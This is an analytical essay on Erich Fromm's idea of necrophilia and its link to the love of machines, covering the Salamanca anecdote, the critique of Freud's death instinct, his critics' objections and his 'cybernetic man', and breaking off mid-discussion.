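# Erich Fromm on necrophilia and the love of machines

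## What did Fromm mean by necrophilia?

Erich Fromm (1900–1980) was a German-born psychoanalyst and social critic who trained in sociology and Freudian analysis. He left Germany for the United States in 1934 and reached a very large readership with *Escape from Freedom* (1941) and *The Art of Loving* (1956). In the early 1960s he began to use the word "necrophilia" for a type of character marked by a passion for whatever is dead, decaying or purely mechanical. Psychiatrists used the word, as most people still do, for sexual desire for corpses. Fromm thought this perversion was only the crudest form of an attitude that many people hold without any sexual element.

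Fromm's account of necrophilia builds on two ideas from his earlier work, character orientation and social character. A character orientation is a lasting pattern of passions that shapes how a person relates to people and things. Two people may both save money, one because the rent is due and the other because parting with anything hurts, but only the second has what Fromm called a hoarding orientation. Social character is the set of traits that most members of a society or class share because they live and work in similar ways. On this view, a society of small shopkeepers will tend to bring up savers without anybody planning it. An orientation can therefore be one person's pathology or something closer to a shared trait of a population, and Fromm eventually claimed that necrophilia could be either.

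Fromm (1963) first set out his idea of necrophilia at length in *War Within Man*, a peace pamphlet. He asked why people with children and grandchildren did not stand up against preparations for nuclear war. Part of his answer was that many of them did not love life, and that some were drawn to death. The publisher, a Quaker organisation called the American Friends Service Committee, invited six scholars to comment and gave Fromm room to reply. He gave the same account of necrophilia a year later in his book *The Heart of Man*.

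### The cry at Salamanca

Fromm took the word from a story about the Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno. On 12 October 1936, three months into the Spanish Civil War, Unamuno presided as rector over a ceremony at the University of Salamanca. General José Millán Astray, founder of the Spanish Foreign Legion, made a speech, and one of his followers shouted the general's motto, "Long live death!" In the version that Fromm quoted, Unamuno responded that he had just heard "a necrophilous and senseless cry". He called the general a war invalid and said that a cripple without the spiritual greatness of Cervantes was likely to look for relief in causing mutilation around him. Fromm thought that Unamuno had touched the core of the problem of evil with the word "necrophilous".

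Historians no longer accept that version as a record of what Unamuno said. Fromm took it from Hugh Thomas's *The Spanish Civil War* (1961), and Thomas took it from a piece that Luis Portillo, an exiled Spanish law lecturer, published in the London magazine *Horizon* in 1941. Delgado Cruz (2018), a librarian at the university, traced these sources in *Arqueología de un mito*. Portillo was not in the hall; that autumn he was doing propaganda work for the Republican government. His *Unamuno's Last Lecture* offered only "the essence" of the speech, and Delgado Cruz reads it as a literary drama of good against evil that no reader of the magazine would have mistaken for history. Thomas then shortened it, touched it up and presented it as a translation of Unamuno's remarks. In Portillo's text the cripple seeks relief in *seeing* mutilation around him, but Thomas wrote "causing" and Fromm copied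 it, so the cripple became someone who destroys rather than someone who bitterly looks on.

Unamuno's exact words are lost, because he improvised and the local newspapers did not print his remarks. A clash certainly took place, and a Republican newspaper had printed a version of the famous line about winning without convincing by late November. Witnesses disagree about whether the general shouted "Long live death!" Eugenio Vegas Latapie, who sat very close to him, remembered him shouting for the death of the "treacherous" intellectuals and denied hearing the motto from him afterwards, though he allowed that the general might have called it out to his legionaries in the uproar. Delgado Cruz prefers the reconstruction by Unamuno's biographer Emilio Salcedo, who interviewed people who were there. In that version the general shouted the motto, but only after he had interrupted Unamuno's speech,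 so the speech was not a response to it. The word "necrophilous" appears in Portillo's text and the versions derived from it, but in none of the press reports or eyewitness accounts that Delgado Cruz reprints. Fromm's key term may well come from Portillo, or even from Ilsa Barea, who translated Portillo's Spanish into English, rather than from Unamuno.

Fromm was not careful with the episode. *Creators and Destroyers* (Fromm, 1964), a magazine version of the argument, dates the speech to 1938, at least a year after Unamuno's death. Without the anecdote, the concept loses a distinguished precedent, but it doesn't depend on it, since it rests on Fromm's descriptions of people.

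### Lovers of death and lovers of life

Fromm described the necrophilous person as someone who likes to talk about sickness, burials and death, and who is fascinated by corpses, decay, dirt and excrement. He considered Hitler a pure case. Most of the traits he described have no obvious connection to corpses, but he claimed that all of them belong to one orientation.

The first trait is a love of force, which Fromm, following the French philosopher Simone Weil, defined as the capacity to turn a human being into a corpse. He reasoned that even when people only want to humiliate someone or take their property, their power to do so ultimately depends on being able and willing to kill. Someone who loves death will therefore love force as a way of life, while other people use it because circumstances push them to. Such a person divides humanity into the powerful and the powerless, much as others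 divide it into men and women, and adores those who kill while despising their victims.

Fromm traced the necrophilous person's need for possession and order to a fear of what is alive. Living things move, change and escape control, so such a person can relate to a flower or a human being only by owning it, and will sometimes give up life rather than property. Fromm's examples are the false mother in the story of Solomon's judgment, who would accept a dead child if it was correctly divided, and Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps and, Fromm wrote, moved them as he would have moved coal. The craving for certainty comes from the same fear. Death is the only certain thing about life, so making life fully predictable would mean killing it. Necrophilous people are also attached to the past, because it can no longer change. Their feelings are sentimental, in that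 they nurse the memory of what they felt yesterday, or believe they felt.

Fromm also thought one could often recognise these people by cold manners, dead-looking skin and the expression of someone who smells something bad. This claim deserves less trust, since his only support for it was a remark about Hitler's face. The mother in Fromm's magazine article is a better example because she is so ordinary. She takes a lively interest in her child's illnesses and failures, expects the worst for the future, and does not respond when the child is happy or notice anything new growing in him. She does no visible harm, but over the years she may smother his joy in life and pass her own orientation on to him.

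Fromm called the opposite orientation biophilia, the love of life. He started from Spinoza's principle that everything strives to persist in its own being, and added that living matter also tends to unite with what is different from it and to grow in a structured way. The biophilous person would rather build than keep, and would rather see something new than have the old confirmed. He looks at wholes before parts, and tries to influence others by love, reason and example. Fromm drew an ethics from this in which good is everything that serves life and evil is everything that serves death. Such a person's conscience works mainly by attraction to joy, so he does not dwell on guilt, which Fromm regarded as a form of self-loathing.

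Fromm wrote that the pure necrophile is insane and the pure biophile is a saint. Almost everyone is a mixture of the two, and what matters is which tendency is stronger and whether the person is aware of it. People in whom the love of death is stronger usually do not know it, because they find reasons to see their hardness as a sensible response to events. Those who do notice how far they have gone may still turn back. Fromm also distinguished three groups when describing destructiveness in a whole society: a few true killers, a large number whose passion to destroy is weaker than their love of life but strong enough for the killers to arouse, and some who would not join in under any circumstances.

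One of the six commentators, the psychiatrist Roy Menninger, nevertheless thought that Fromm had divided humanity into two species, the good and the bad. He found this close to theology, a modern way of casting out devils. He argued that the same aggressive drive lies behind a murder, a hard-fought game of squash and an executive's struggle to keep a company alive. Most behaviour, in his view, mixes aggressive and erotic drives so thoroughly that neither label fits. He also thought that, on Fromm's principles, a man who died defending his family would count as a lover of death.

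Fromm replied, with some irritation, by quoting his own sentences about blends. He pointed out that he had set apart hostility in defence of life, dignity or property from the start, and said that equating death with badness would be "simple nonsense". He is right about what he literally wrote, but Menninger had some excuse for his reading. Fromm declares in the essay that there is no more fundamental distinction between human beings than the one between those who love death and those who love life. In a passage on sadism and similar perversions, he also calls "the blending between life and death" the one fundamental perversion, a few pages away from his statement that most people are blends. Menninger had picked out exactly this phrase, and Fromm's reply does not deal with it. The two also disagreed on substance. Menninger thought that aggression supplies some of the energy for constructive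 work, so that one could not remove it without loss, whereas Fromm thought a person would simply be better without necrophilia.

The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin wrote that, by Fromm's description, many ascetic saints would be necrophiles, including St Francis of Assisi. So would the Buddha and most Buddhists of the first five centuries, who revered life so much that they refused to kill even poisonous snakes. Fromm said this puzzled him, because these were men of the greatest compassion, and their teaching that salvation lies in overcoming a greedy attachment to life has nothing to do with taking satisfaction in death.

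That answer is consistent with Fromm's idea that character depends on motive rather than behaviour. But much of his portrait consists of outward signs, such as talking about death or liking darkness and caves, and a hermit may show them all. Fromm even quoted, as a model of the biophilous attitude, Spinoza's remark that a free man thinks of death least of all things, a standard many saints would not meet. If St Francis escapes the label because of his motives, then outward signs alone are not enough to apply it to anyone, and someone has to interpret each case. Fromm insisted that the necrophilous type was more than a summary of scattered traits. Whether force, hoarding, tidiness and morbid talk occur together in the same people is an empirical question, and in 1963 he had no survey to answer it, only his patients and some historical figures.

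### The quarrel with Freud

Fromm's distinction between the affinity to life and the affinity to death resembles one that Freud drew in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920). Freud proposed that all living matter carries two opposed drives. Eros binds cells, organisms and people into larger unities, while the death instinct works to undo those unities and return life to the inorganic state it came from. The death instinct can turn outward, as destructiveness, or inward, as self-destruction, and it often mixes with sexuality, as in sadism. Fromm accepted that the two affinities form the most fundamental contradiction in human beings, but he denied that both are instincts.

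Fromm's reasons for rejecting Freud's death instinct were of unequal weight. First, Freud had derived the instinct from a compulsion of living things to repeat earlier states, which Fromm considered speculation. Second, Fromm observed that most organisms fight extremely hard for their lives. He also reported Freud's answer, that the organism wishes to die in its own fashion and so resists every short cut. The third reason is the most interesting. If everyone carries a roughly constant quantity of death instinct, and it can go only outward or inward, then people who do little harm to others should do a good deal of harm to themselves. Fromm saw no such trade-off, since most people are neither very destructive nor much given to masochism, illness or self-harm. He backed this with general observation and no figures, and a Freudian could say that Eros binds part of the death instinct so that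 it shows in neither direction. Still, anyone who holds that the quantity is fixed has to explain why the trade-off doesn't appear.

Fromm replaced Freud's two instincts with a single tendency to live and grow, which he considered the primary potentiality of any living being. In his view, love of death is a "secondary potentiality" that develops to the extent that the primary one does not. He compared the primary potentiality to a seed, which grows only if it gets the right moisture and temperature. If a person does not get the equivalent conditions, necrophilous tendencies emerge and take over. Freud saw the death instinct as part of normal biology, whereas Fromm saw necrophilia as a pathology, and the most malignant one.

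If Freud was right, upbringing and society can affect only the direction of the death instinct. Fromm thought they could change how much love of death there is, so it makes sense to ask whether one society produces more of it than another.

Fromm explains why a failure to grow should produce love of death, and not just apathy, by starting from the human situation. Instinct determines people much less than it determines animals, and people know that they are separate, small and at the mercy of events. They want to rise above the condition of a creature, and one way to do so is to create something. A person who cannot create can rise above life by destroying it, and the thrill of power briefly covers the sense of powerlessness. The psychology is plausible, but by explaining necrophilia through impotence, Fromm blurs his own distinction from the start of the essay. There he had separated necrophilous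 hostility from "compensatory" hostility, the violence of people who feel impotent and use force to hide it.

### What produces it

Fromm admitted that he had no satisfactory explanation for why the necrophilous orientation develops, or why it develops more strongly in some people or groups than in others, and that he had found none in the psychoanalytic literature. He offered tentative suggestions based on his clinical practice and his observation of groups.

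Fromm thought the most important condition for a child to develop a love of life is to be with people who love life. They pass it on by gesture and tone of voice, and preaching does not help. He also listed warm contact in infancy, freedom from threats, stimulation, and a chance to use one's own powers. He thought the opposite conditions favour necrophilia: growing up among death-loving people, fright, lack of stimulation, a routine and uninteresting life, and bureaucratic order in place of direct human relations.

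Fromm named three social conditions for the love of life. People need enough security that defence and hunger do not consume their energy. They need justice, meaning that no class uses another for its own ends. They also need active freedom, the freedom to create, to venture and to take responsibility. He stressed freedom most, because he believed that a safe and just society could still turn its members into automatons, and that love of death would then grow in it.

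This explanation is thin. The leading cause of necrophilia on the list is the company of necrophiles, which explains how necrophilia spreads but not how it began. Many people grow up with fear or dull routine and do not come to love death, and Fromm gave no way to tell how much deprivation is enough to cause it.

Fromm's other explanation drew on Freud's "anal character", the orderly, stingy and stubborn type that Freud traced to the period of toilet training. In a 1963 footnote, Fromm said that this type and his own largely coincide, the anal character being the common, milder form and the necrophilous character the malignant extreme. Ten years later, in *The Anatomy of Human Destructiveness*, he described a scale on which the anal or hoarding character becomes sadistic with more than the usual hostility and narcissism, and necrophilous with still more. Davis, in *Review Fromm, E.: The Anatomy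 of Human Destructiveness* (1976), was disappointed that Fromm gave only a few brief remarks to the origin of these characters, the point of greatest interest to practising analysts. Fromm had also conceded that the scale does not fit "cybernetic man", his name for the unfeeling, machine-absorbed type he thought typical of modern society. Davis wanted to look earlier, to murderous rage in the first months of life, and suspected that Fromm had rediscovered the narcissistic character under a new name. Both accounts are psychoanalytic conjectures, but the complaint that the origins remain unexplained is harder to dismiss, since Fromm had made it himself in 1963.

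### The version of 1973

The later book improved Fromm's account of aggression by distinguishing two kinds. Benign aggression is a defensive response to a threat or frustration. Humans share it with other animals, and it helped their ancestors survive. Malignant aggression is found only in humans, and it is satisfying in itself, without any threat to respond to or anything to gain. It comes from character, as love, greed and ambition do. Fromm was arguing against both Freud and the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. Lorenz's theory was that aggressive energy builds up in the organism until something releases it.

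Malignant aggression takes two forms, sadism and necrophilia. In 1963 Fromm treated them as closely related and expected to find the wish to torture and the wish to kill in the same person, but in 1973 he separated them by their aims. The core of sadism, in a sentence that Davis quotes, is "the passion to have absolute and unrestricted control over a living being". The sadist therefore needs the victim alive, while the necrophile wants the destruction itself. The distinction is less clear in actual people. In 1963 Fromm grouped Stalin with Hitler as a leader whom necrophiles loved for his readiness to kill, but the later book uses Stalin as an example of sadism because he liked to assure people of their safety after he had already ordered their arrest.

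Davis takes from the book a definition of necrophilia as "the passionate attraction to all that is dead, decayed, putrid, sickly". The definition also includes a passion to turn what is alive into something "unalive", to tear living structures apart, and to destroy for destruction's sake, as well as "the exclusive interest in all that is purely mechanical". Although a new engine has neither died nor decayed, Fromm included this interest in the mechanical because he saw life as growth, and a machine does not grow.

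## Why did Fromm treat love of machines as a form of necrophilia?

Fromm made his case about machines in 1963 and 1964, starting from a definition of life as structured growth and of the mechanical as its opposite. *Die Faszination der Gewalt und die Liebe zum Leben* (Fromm, 1967), the German text of an article for the American magazine *McCall's*, explains the definition with fruit trees. An apple tree will never turn into a cherry tree, because its chromosomes set its form, but nobody can predict exactly how it will grow. Anyone who looks after living things must accept surprises, which people who build machines try to eliminate.

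A necrophilous person fears whatever he cannot control, so he will be more comfortable with machines. In *Erich Fromm and Technology*, the Italian psychoanalyst Romano Biancoli (1988) argued that because human instincts are weak, people must keep making decisions without knowing how things will turn out, and those who cannot bear the risk find relief in a machine's predictability. Biancoli thought the relief was partly an illusion, since the people who control a machine's workings do not control its effects on human life as a whole.

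Someone with this fear can also try to make living things behave like objects. Fromm wrote that such a man may dream of a woman as a car. The man knows which buttons to push, enjoys making her "race", and watches coldly.

Fromm used Adolf Eichmann as an example of the same attitude in an office. He thought it irrelevant whether Eichmann hated the Jews he sent to the camps, because Eichmann hardly noticed that they were human beings. In Fromm's account, Eichmann cared about obedience and the smooth running of the organisation, and had turned all life into "administration of things". This is a disturbing picture of a man who could kill without any passion for killing, which makes him an awkward example of a lover of death. Fromm did say that Eichmann was fascinated by death as well as order, but everything he reported about Eichmann concerns order.

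### The gadget man

Fromm thought modern industry was spreading a milder version of this attitude through whole populations. In his view, an industrial society exists mainly to produce things, and people come to worship what they have made, which he called idolatry, and end up resembling it. Bureaucracies in giant factories, cities and countries treat people as numbers, using the statistical rules of mass behaviour. Good wages and kind managers do not solve this, he wrote, because "things, too, can be treated nicely". In his 1964 magazine article, Fromm added that the system steers people's tastes towards predictable and profitable consumption, and that standardised tests favour the mediocre over the daring. He saw the same tendencies in communist and capitalist countries.

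The article called the product of this system *homo mechanicus*, the "gadget man", who is more interested in sports cars, television sets and space travel than in women, love, nature or food. Fromm illustrated him with a *New Yorker* cartoon in which a salesgirl recommends a perfume to a young woman by saying, "It smells like a new sports car." *Homo mechanicus* still enjoys sex and drink, but he expects there to be a button that brings happiness, and Fromm remarked that many people go to a psychoanalyst hoping to learn where it is.

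From there Fromm moved quickly to weapons. He thought it not too far-fetched to assume that the gadget man feels more pride in devices that can kill millions within minutes than fear at the prospect of such killing. In Fromm's account, this man becomes indifferent to life, then fascinated by the mechanical, and "eventually attracted by death and total destruction". The cartoon suggests that readers in the 1960s recognised a man who cared too much about his car, but it is not evidence that such a man would come to welcome the end of the world.

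Fromm's best evidence was the *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, in which the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti declared a roaring motor-car more beautiful than the *Victory of Samothrace*, the ancient Greek statue in the Louvre. A few points later, Marinetti glorified war as the world's only "health giver", together with militarism, "the beautiful Ideas that kill" and contempt for women. Fromm believed the manifesto was probably the first clear expression of the affinity between love of machines and love of destruction.

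The manifesto does show that one man could celebrate both together. But Marinetti fits Fromm's description of the necrophile badly. Fromm's necrophile clings to the past and to order, whereas Marinetti wanted to destroy museums and libraries, praised rebellion and the anarchist, and asked why anyone should look back. Fromm allowed that people have the necrophile's traits to different degrees, but Marinetti showed the opposite of several. If the category includes both people who cling to the past and people who want to demolish it, it is hard to say whom it excludes.

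Fromm wrote in both years that industrial production is not necessarily contrary to the principles of life, and in 1967 he denied that people would have to abandon mass production in order to love life. He cared about whether a society organises human life on mechanical principles or makes its machines serve human life, so the number of machines a society has would not measure its necrophilia. He called a society whose machines serve human life "humanist industrialism" and admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to achieve it.

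### The weak protest against nuclear war

Fromm wanted this argument to explain why so few people protested against preparations for nuclear war. Earlier wars had some rationale, such as defence, gain, liberation or glory. A war that burned half of a country's population within hours would have none, and he expected the survivors to envy the dead. He thought any satisfactory explanation of the public's calm had to include people's weak love of life.

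Fromm saw the obvious objection that no culture had ever offered more fun, and replied that people mistake excitement for joy. He argued that millions lead comfortable, humdrum lives, and that nothing excites them more than reading about a murder or watching a fatal crash at a motor race. He also pointed to the strategists, whom he called "atomologists", who discussed the balance sheet of total or half-total destruction with gusto. Less persuasively, he cited expressions such as "thrilled to death".

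Roy Menninger offered two other explanations for the lack of protest. People who fear weakness or invasion may believe that strong weapons will protect them, and most supporters of the nuclear arsenal sincerely wanted to avoid a nuclear catastrophe. He also thought that people could not truly imagine a megaton because they had never experienced anything like one. Neither explanation requires a dislike of life, and fear of attack belongs with the defensive hostility that Fromm did not count as necrophilia. Fromm did not discuss these points in his reply to Menninger, although his case depended on the ordinary explanations being insufficient.

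Two other commentators objected to explaining war by psychology at all. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau recalled that Francis I of France, asked why he always fought Charles V, supposedly answered that they both wanted Italy. Morgenthau wrote that for two centuries Russia's rulers had a vital interest in dominating Poland, whatever their characters. He thought that psychological explanations distract statesmen from their real task of finding compromises between conflicting interests. The theologian Paul Tillich accepted that people have suicidal and sadistic tendencies and that war gives these tendencies an outlet, but he held that wars break out because power structures collide. He argued that blaming the tendencies confuses an occasion with a cause.

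Fromm said he fully agreed with them. The essay's working title had been "On the Psychological Causes of War", and he changed it because he had never meant that psychology was the whole explanation. He wrote that it would have been better to say that necrophilia is one of the things that make war possible. He argued that any war requires people with certain fears, hatreds and suspicions, just as an all-destructive war requires destructive weapons.

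This position is sensible but much weaker than the essay's. Fromm added that such psychological factors vary in degree but "have always existed", so leaders can count on them whenever economic and political conditions lead to war. If people before the industrial age already had enough of these drives for any war their rulers wanted, explaining why wars are possible does not require *homo mechanicus*.

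### Did industry make people more destructive?

The psychiatrist Jerome Frank asked how anyone could know that people before the industrial age were less necrophilous. Senseless killing and wars of extermination have broken out periodically since the dawn of history. He suggested that Americans of the day might be more considerate of others than any people before them, and that this had made them more aware of dehumanising forces that had always existed.

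Fromm granted the point about sensitivity but said the opposite was also true. Vast numbers of people had remained unmoved by the Nazi murders and by the bombing of Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He doubted that anything like the Dreyfus affair, in which the wrongful conviction of one French officer outraged the Western world, could stir such indignation again. His explanation was that people still lived in a tradition of social progress while a new, dehumanised society was only beginning to form. This may be so, but it does not answer Frank's question about earlier societies, and much of the evidence for it would have to come from the future.

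Frank's other suggestion was that people just want excitement. Hardship used to supply it, but in a comfortable society people have to create it through violent entertainment, sex, delinquency, drink and drugs. Fromm said this was close to what he had in mind, because people whose lives have stopped being interesting may turn to destruction to escape unbearable boredom. But if Frank was right, a bored man should be about as happy climbing a mountain as watching a film full of killings, while a lover of death should prefer the film.

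Frank also thought Fromm had underrated the power of group standards. He believed that the SS men who burned children alive and the Hindus who renounced violence were interchangeable in their own natures, and some of Gandhi's followers had joined in the killing after the partition of India. Fromm thanked him for raising something he had left out, and agreed that most people could behave like devils or saints depending on their group's standards, which would make a population's violence poor evidence of its character.

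Pitirim Sorokin had calculated that kings and absolute rulers murdered parents, spouses and other close relatives at twenty to fifty times the rate of their subjects. His studies of Greek, Roman and Western history also showed that deaths in wars and revolutions varied enormously over twenty-five centuries, and that the twentieth century was the bloodiest, even in proportion to population. He argued that a constant instinct could not explain such variation.

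This objection works better against Freud than against Fromm, who did not regard love of death as a constant instinct. Fromm answered that kings killed their relatives because the stakes were high and murder was often the only way to the throne. He attributed the last of Sorokin's findings, that the twentieth century was the deadliest, to the destructiveness of its weapons, which he considered a result of scientific and technical progress "and not of necrophilia". This concession gave up the most obvious statistical support for his thesis, since the most murderous century was also the most mechanised.

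### From indifference to attraction

In 1963 Fromm wrote that people who live among machines and bureaucracies must become "more distant to life and more attracted to death". In 1964 he wrote that they must become "indifferent to life, even attracted to death". In *The Revolution of Hope* (Fromm, 1968), he described attraction to what is not alive as a matter of degree. Its milder form leads to indifference towards life, and its extreme form is necrophilia, the attraction to death and decay.

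A person who does not care whether a bird lives is not obviously on the way to enjoying its death, though a scale implies that indifference and necrophilia differ only in degree. To justify the word "necessarily," Fromm had to explain how one turns into the other, and he offered at least three explanations in different places.

Fromm gave his shortest explanation in his 1963 essay. A human being is not made to be a thing, so someone whom society turns into one "becomes desperate and wants to kill all life". He gave a fuller explanation in 1967. A person with an intense need for order tries to impose it on living things, and when they do not submit, his disappointment turns into rage and he tries to stifle or kill them. The third explanation, which Fromm gave to Frank, concerns boredom. He returned to it in 1968, when he asked who would not eventually prefer an exciting gamble with death to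 the dullness of the "organization man". He counted road accidents and preparations for nuclear war among the signs of such gambling.

So Fromm did argue for the step, and the account of thwarted control is believable for some parents and tyrants. But none of the three describes the gadget man. He is not desperate, because he believes he is having a good time. He has no reason to rage at his car and radio, which do what he wants. One could just as well argue that machines give people with a strong need for control something harmless to control. Boredom fits him better, but in that case Frank's simpler explanation is available.

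Fromm hardly needed to claim an epidemic of attraction to death to answer the question about nuclear protest. People who are merely indifferent to life will not march to defend it, and this explanation is more modest and easier to believe. At the end of the 1967 article, Fromm himself wrote that indifference is worse than suffering, and the worst thing in life, because people who suffer can try to remove the cause, while people who feel nothing are paralysed.

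Fromm's starting definition also has a problem. If necrophilia is love of whatever is not alive, then a man who loves machines is a necrophile by definition. But "not alive" covers both machines and corpses, and the definition gives no reason to expect that someone who loves machines will be drawn to corpses or to killing. We would need to observe such people to find that out.

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan made a related complaint in his 1965 review of *The Heart of Man* for The New York Review of Books, titled *The Heart of Erich Fromm*. He wrote that Fromm's words mean only what their user has already decided is ideal, and that growth cannot define what is good because "cancers also 'grow'". Fromm could answer that a cancer's growth is not structured, since he had always included structure in the definition. But then structure is what makes growth good, and someone still has to say which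 structures are good and why. Kaplan also found it impossible to separate observation from inference in Fromm's account of human beings, and the sequence from sports cars to mass death is a fair example.

In 1967 Fromm qualified the link he had drawn between machines and lifelessness. To someone who loves life, he wrote, even a stone or water becomes alive, and a drinking glass can come alive if a person handles it as an artist would. The deciding factor is therefore how a person relates to an object. A mechanic who spends his Sundays listening to an old engine may have the attentive attitude that Fromm praised. In 1963 Fromm had also noted that children often take things apart out of curiosity, which only looks destructive. Given these qualifications, a fondness for machines could no longer count by itself as a symptom of necrophilia.

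In *Moderne Technik und Nekrophilie* (1990), the German educational theorist Ludwig Pongratz defended Fromm by changing the standard of proof. He accepted that empirical research alone cannot decide whether modern technology promotes necrophilia. Because psychoanalysis interprets hidden connections and corrects itself through clinical experience, he asked whether Fromm's account was internally coherent. In Pongratz's own version, technical standards spread from the factory into everyday life and wear away people's capacity for experience, until they are sickened by blood yet ready to press any button. This describes remote killing better than an attraction to corpses would. But coherence is a weak test, as Frank's account is coherent too. Fromm himself wanted more than coherence, since he proposed a survey to check his thesis.

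### The manlike computer

*The Revolution of Hope* extended the argument to computers. Biancoli reports that Fromm saw two principles at work in technological society: people must make whatever is technically possible, and they must maximise efficiency and output. In *The Revolution of Hope*, Fromm connected treating technical progress as the highest value with a deep emotional attraction to the mechanical. He thought one symptom was the growing popularity of the idea that engineers could build computers no different from humans in thinking, feeling or anything else.

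Fromm cited two books. In *Mechanical Man* (1968), Dean Wooldridge predicted that people would be able to manufacture computers completely indistinguishable from human beings. In *Computation* (1967), Marvin Minsky, a leading computer scientist, wrote more cautiously that there was no reason to suppose machines have limitations humans do not share.

Fromm did not try to refute either of them, and he did not think the main problem was whether anyone could build such a machine. He asked why the idea had become popular when nothing seemed more important than making existing human beings more rational and peaceful. He suspected that it often expressed a "flight from life" into the mechanical and the purely cerebral. He also observed that many people already acted like robots, and that once most people did, building robots like men would be no problem.

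Fromm wrote that the computer "can serve the enhancement of life in many respects", but he called it pathological to think that computers replace human beings and life.

Fromm's suspicion concerns motives, so it has no bearing on whether a manlike computer is possible, and he did not claim that it did. It is a weak diagnosis because he gave no evidence about why Wooldridge, Minsky or anyone else found the idea attractive. A scientist might want to build a thinking machine to understand how living people think. Fromm also failed to distinguish the wish to build something like a human being from the wish to replace human beings with it, though a person can have the first without the second.

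## Who is "cybernetic man"?

In 1973 Fromm returned to the question of who would find a manlike computer attractive. His answer, in the twelfth chapter of *The Anatomy of Human Destructiveness*, was a character he called cybernetic man. The name comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Lankau (2025), in *Human intelligence and autonomy*, traces today's talk of intelligent machines to the ten Macy Conferences of 1946 to 1953, whose participants wanted a single science for the human brain and the electronic computer. Fromm used "cybernetic" to describe people who have come to treat themselves as a kind of apparatus.

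### The worship of technique

Fromm began with everyday habits, such as those of men who are more tender towards their cars than towards their wives. They wash the car themselves even when they could pay somebody to do it, give it a pet name, and worry at the slightest sign of trouble. Tourists take photographs instead of looking, and come home with proof that they were there. Some owners of expensive record players use music mainly to test the equipment. Shop assistants do the simplest sums by machine, and people drive to the end of the block. All of these people let a device replace something they could have done or felt themselves, and do nothing more than operate it.

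Fromm said that using a car or a camera does not show that someone is necrophilous, and that an engineer who loves building machines may also love people, nature and art. Devotion to devices becomes necrophilous only when it has replaced an interest in living things. This is a better test than anything he offered in 1964, because one could apply it by finding out what else a person cares about. It also weakens his examples, since a man washing his car on a Saturday may be getting it ready to take his family to the sea.

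Fromm then turned to war, discussing first Marinetti and then the bombing of cities. In the Second World War, he wrote, air crews killed thousands of people within minutes and hardly felt that they were killing anyone. One man flew the plane, another navigated and another released the bombs, all concentrating on handling a complicated machine according to a careful plan. They knew what the bombs would do but barely felt it, and Fromm thought this was why most of them felt no guilt. He compared them to factory workers who each perform one operation and have no relation to the finished product. He believed that killing organised in this way has no limit, because nobody feels that he is destroying anything.

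This is the most persuasive part of the chapter, but Fromm noticed that it raises a problem for the rest, because the crews he described had no passion for destruction. He asked whether modern technical man was really a necrophile or only an automaton with little love and little wish to destroy, and he admitted that the question was not easy.

### Mumford's megamachine

Fromm took his picture of cybernetic man's society from Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology. Mumford's "megamachine" is a society organised so that people work as parts of one machine. As Swer explains in *The road to Necropolis* (2003), Mumford found the model in ancient Egypt and thought that modern capitalists had revived it with far greater forces. They could do so because people shared what he called the myth of the machine, a belief that the machine is the best pattern for life in all its forms.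 Fromm was struck by the link Mumford drew between such societies and death, as in Egypt, where the megamachine's labourers built enormous tombs.

Mumford also explained how machine-worship turns destructive. In Swer's account, the megamachine satisfies every need that it can turn into a product, and people learn to forget their other needs and come to depend on it completely. But their pleasures take no effort and don't connect them with anything real, so their instinctual energy stays frustrated, builds up and finally breaks out in destruction. Mumford named the stages of a dying civilisation Parasitopolis, the city of parasites, Patholopolis, the city of diseases, and Necropolis, the city of the dead. He thought that people who want life to have the perfection of a machine are unknowingly wishing for death.

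The idea of a hidden wish for death is close to Fromm's view, and both men denied that Freud's death instinct was innate. The explanation through frustrated energy would have been harder for Fromm to use, because it depends on a force that builds up until it discharges, an idea he had rejected in Freud and Lorenz. So he adopted Mumford's description of society without the process that makes it violent in Mumford's theory. Egypt is also an awkward example for an argument about cars and computers, since the pharaohs treated people as machine parts without any modern technology.

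### Intellect without feeling

Cybernetic man's most striking trait is the split between his thinking and his feeling. Fromm also called him "monocerebral", because he approaches the world and himself with the intellect alone. He wants to know how things work and how to build or manipulate them. His feelings have withered from lack of use, and those that remain are crude, such as the wish to win or the excitement of speed and noise.

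He is also alienated, by which Fromm means that he no longer experiences his acts and powers as his own. He regards his body and skills as tools for success, and sex as a technique. He has no plan for his life beyond doing whatever technology makes possible next. In his review of the book, Davis described the type's "total absorption in the intellectual world of things".

Fromm thought cybernetic man identifies so closely with his machines that he is as vain about them as about himself, and that he and they now depend on each other. Machines feed and protect him, so they have replaced nature as his mother.

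This description partly overlaps with that of the gadget man of 1964, *Homo mechanicus*, a consumer who thought he was having a good time. Cybernetic man may design the machines or run the organisation, and his trouble is more emotional poverty than vulgar taste. This makes him a more serious figure and harder to recognise, since a reserved person interested in how things work can look much like him from outside.

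### Corpses and clean machines

The older type of necrophile in the chapter is far more lurid than cybernetic man. Fromm drew on the criminologist Hans von Hentig for cases of people who feel drawn to graves, funeral flowers, portraits of the dead or the smell of decay, and of others who cut corpses to pieces. Cybernetic man would find all of this disgusting and likes aluminium and glass instead. He also has hardly any of the older type's violent passions.

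Fromm called the love of machines necrophilia, as he did the attraction to dead and decaying things, because he believed that only the symbols of death had changed. In his view, people who turn everything into an artefact, from their food to their own organs, live in a dead world, where clean, shining machines stand for death as corpses and excrement once did. He thought the cleanliness was deceptive, since the same civilisation was poisoning its air, water and soil and making the world literally stink. People knew about the pollution and the preparations for nuclear war, but those in charge carried on. Fromm attributed this to a necrophilous element in their character that kept them from acting on what they knew, and he thought it made little difference whether they intended the result.

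That last step breaks the rule Fromm used to defend the ascetic saints against Sorokin. If a man's motives can show that he isn't a lover of death, even when he looks like one, the same should hold for the manager who pollutes a river because the alternative is expensive. People fail to act on what they know for many reasons, often because nobody else is acting.

Fromm had another answer, taken from Freud. He wrote that most people in a technical society are unaware of its deadness, but that what they repress often returns, and their fascination with decay then shows openly. This may happen in some people, but it is hard to use as a general account, because the theory treats an interest in death as confirmation and explains a lack of interest as repression.

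### Miser or schizophrenic?

Fromm admitted that the new type did not fit his theory that necrophilia is an extreme form of the anal character. Cybernetic man is not especially stingy, and dirt does not fascinate him. His lack of feeling stands out, and Fromm saw in it a striking likeness to schizophrenia, a word that means "split mind."

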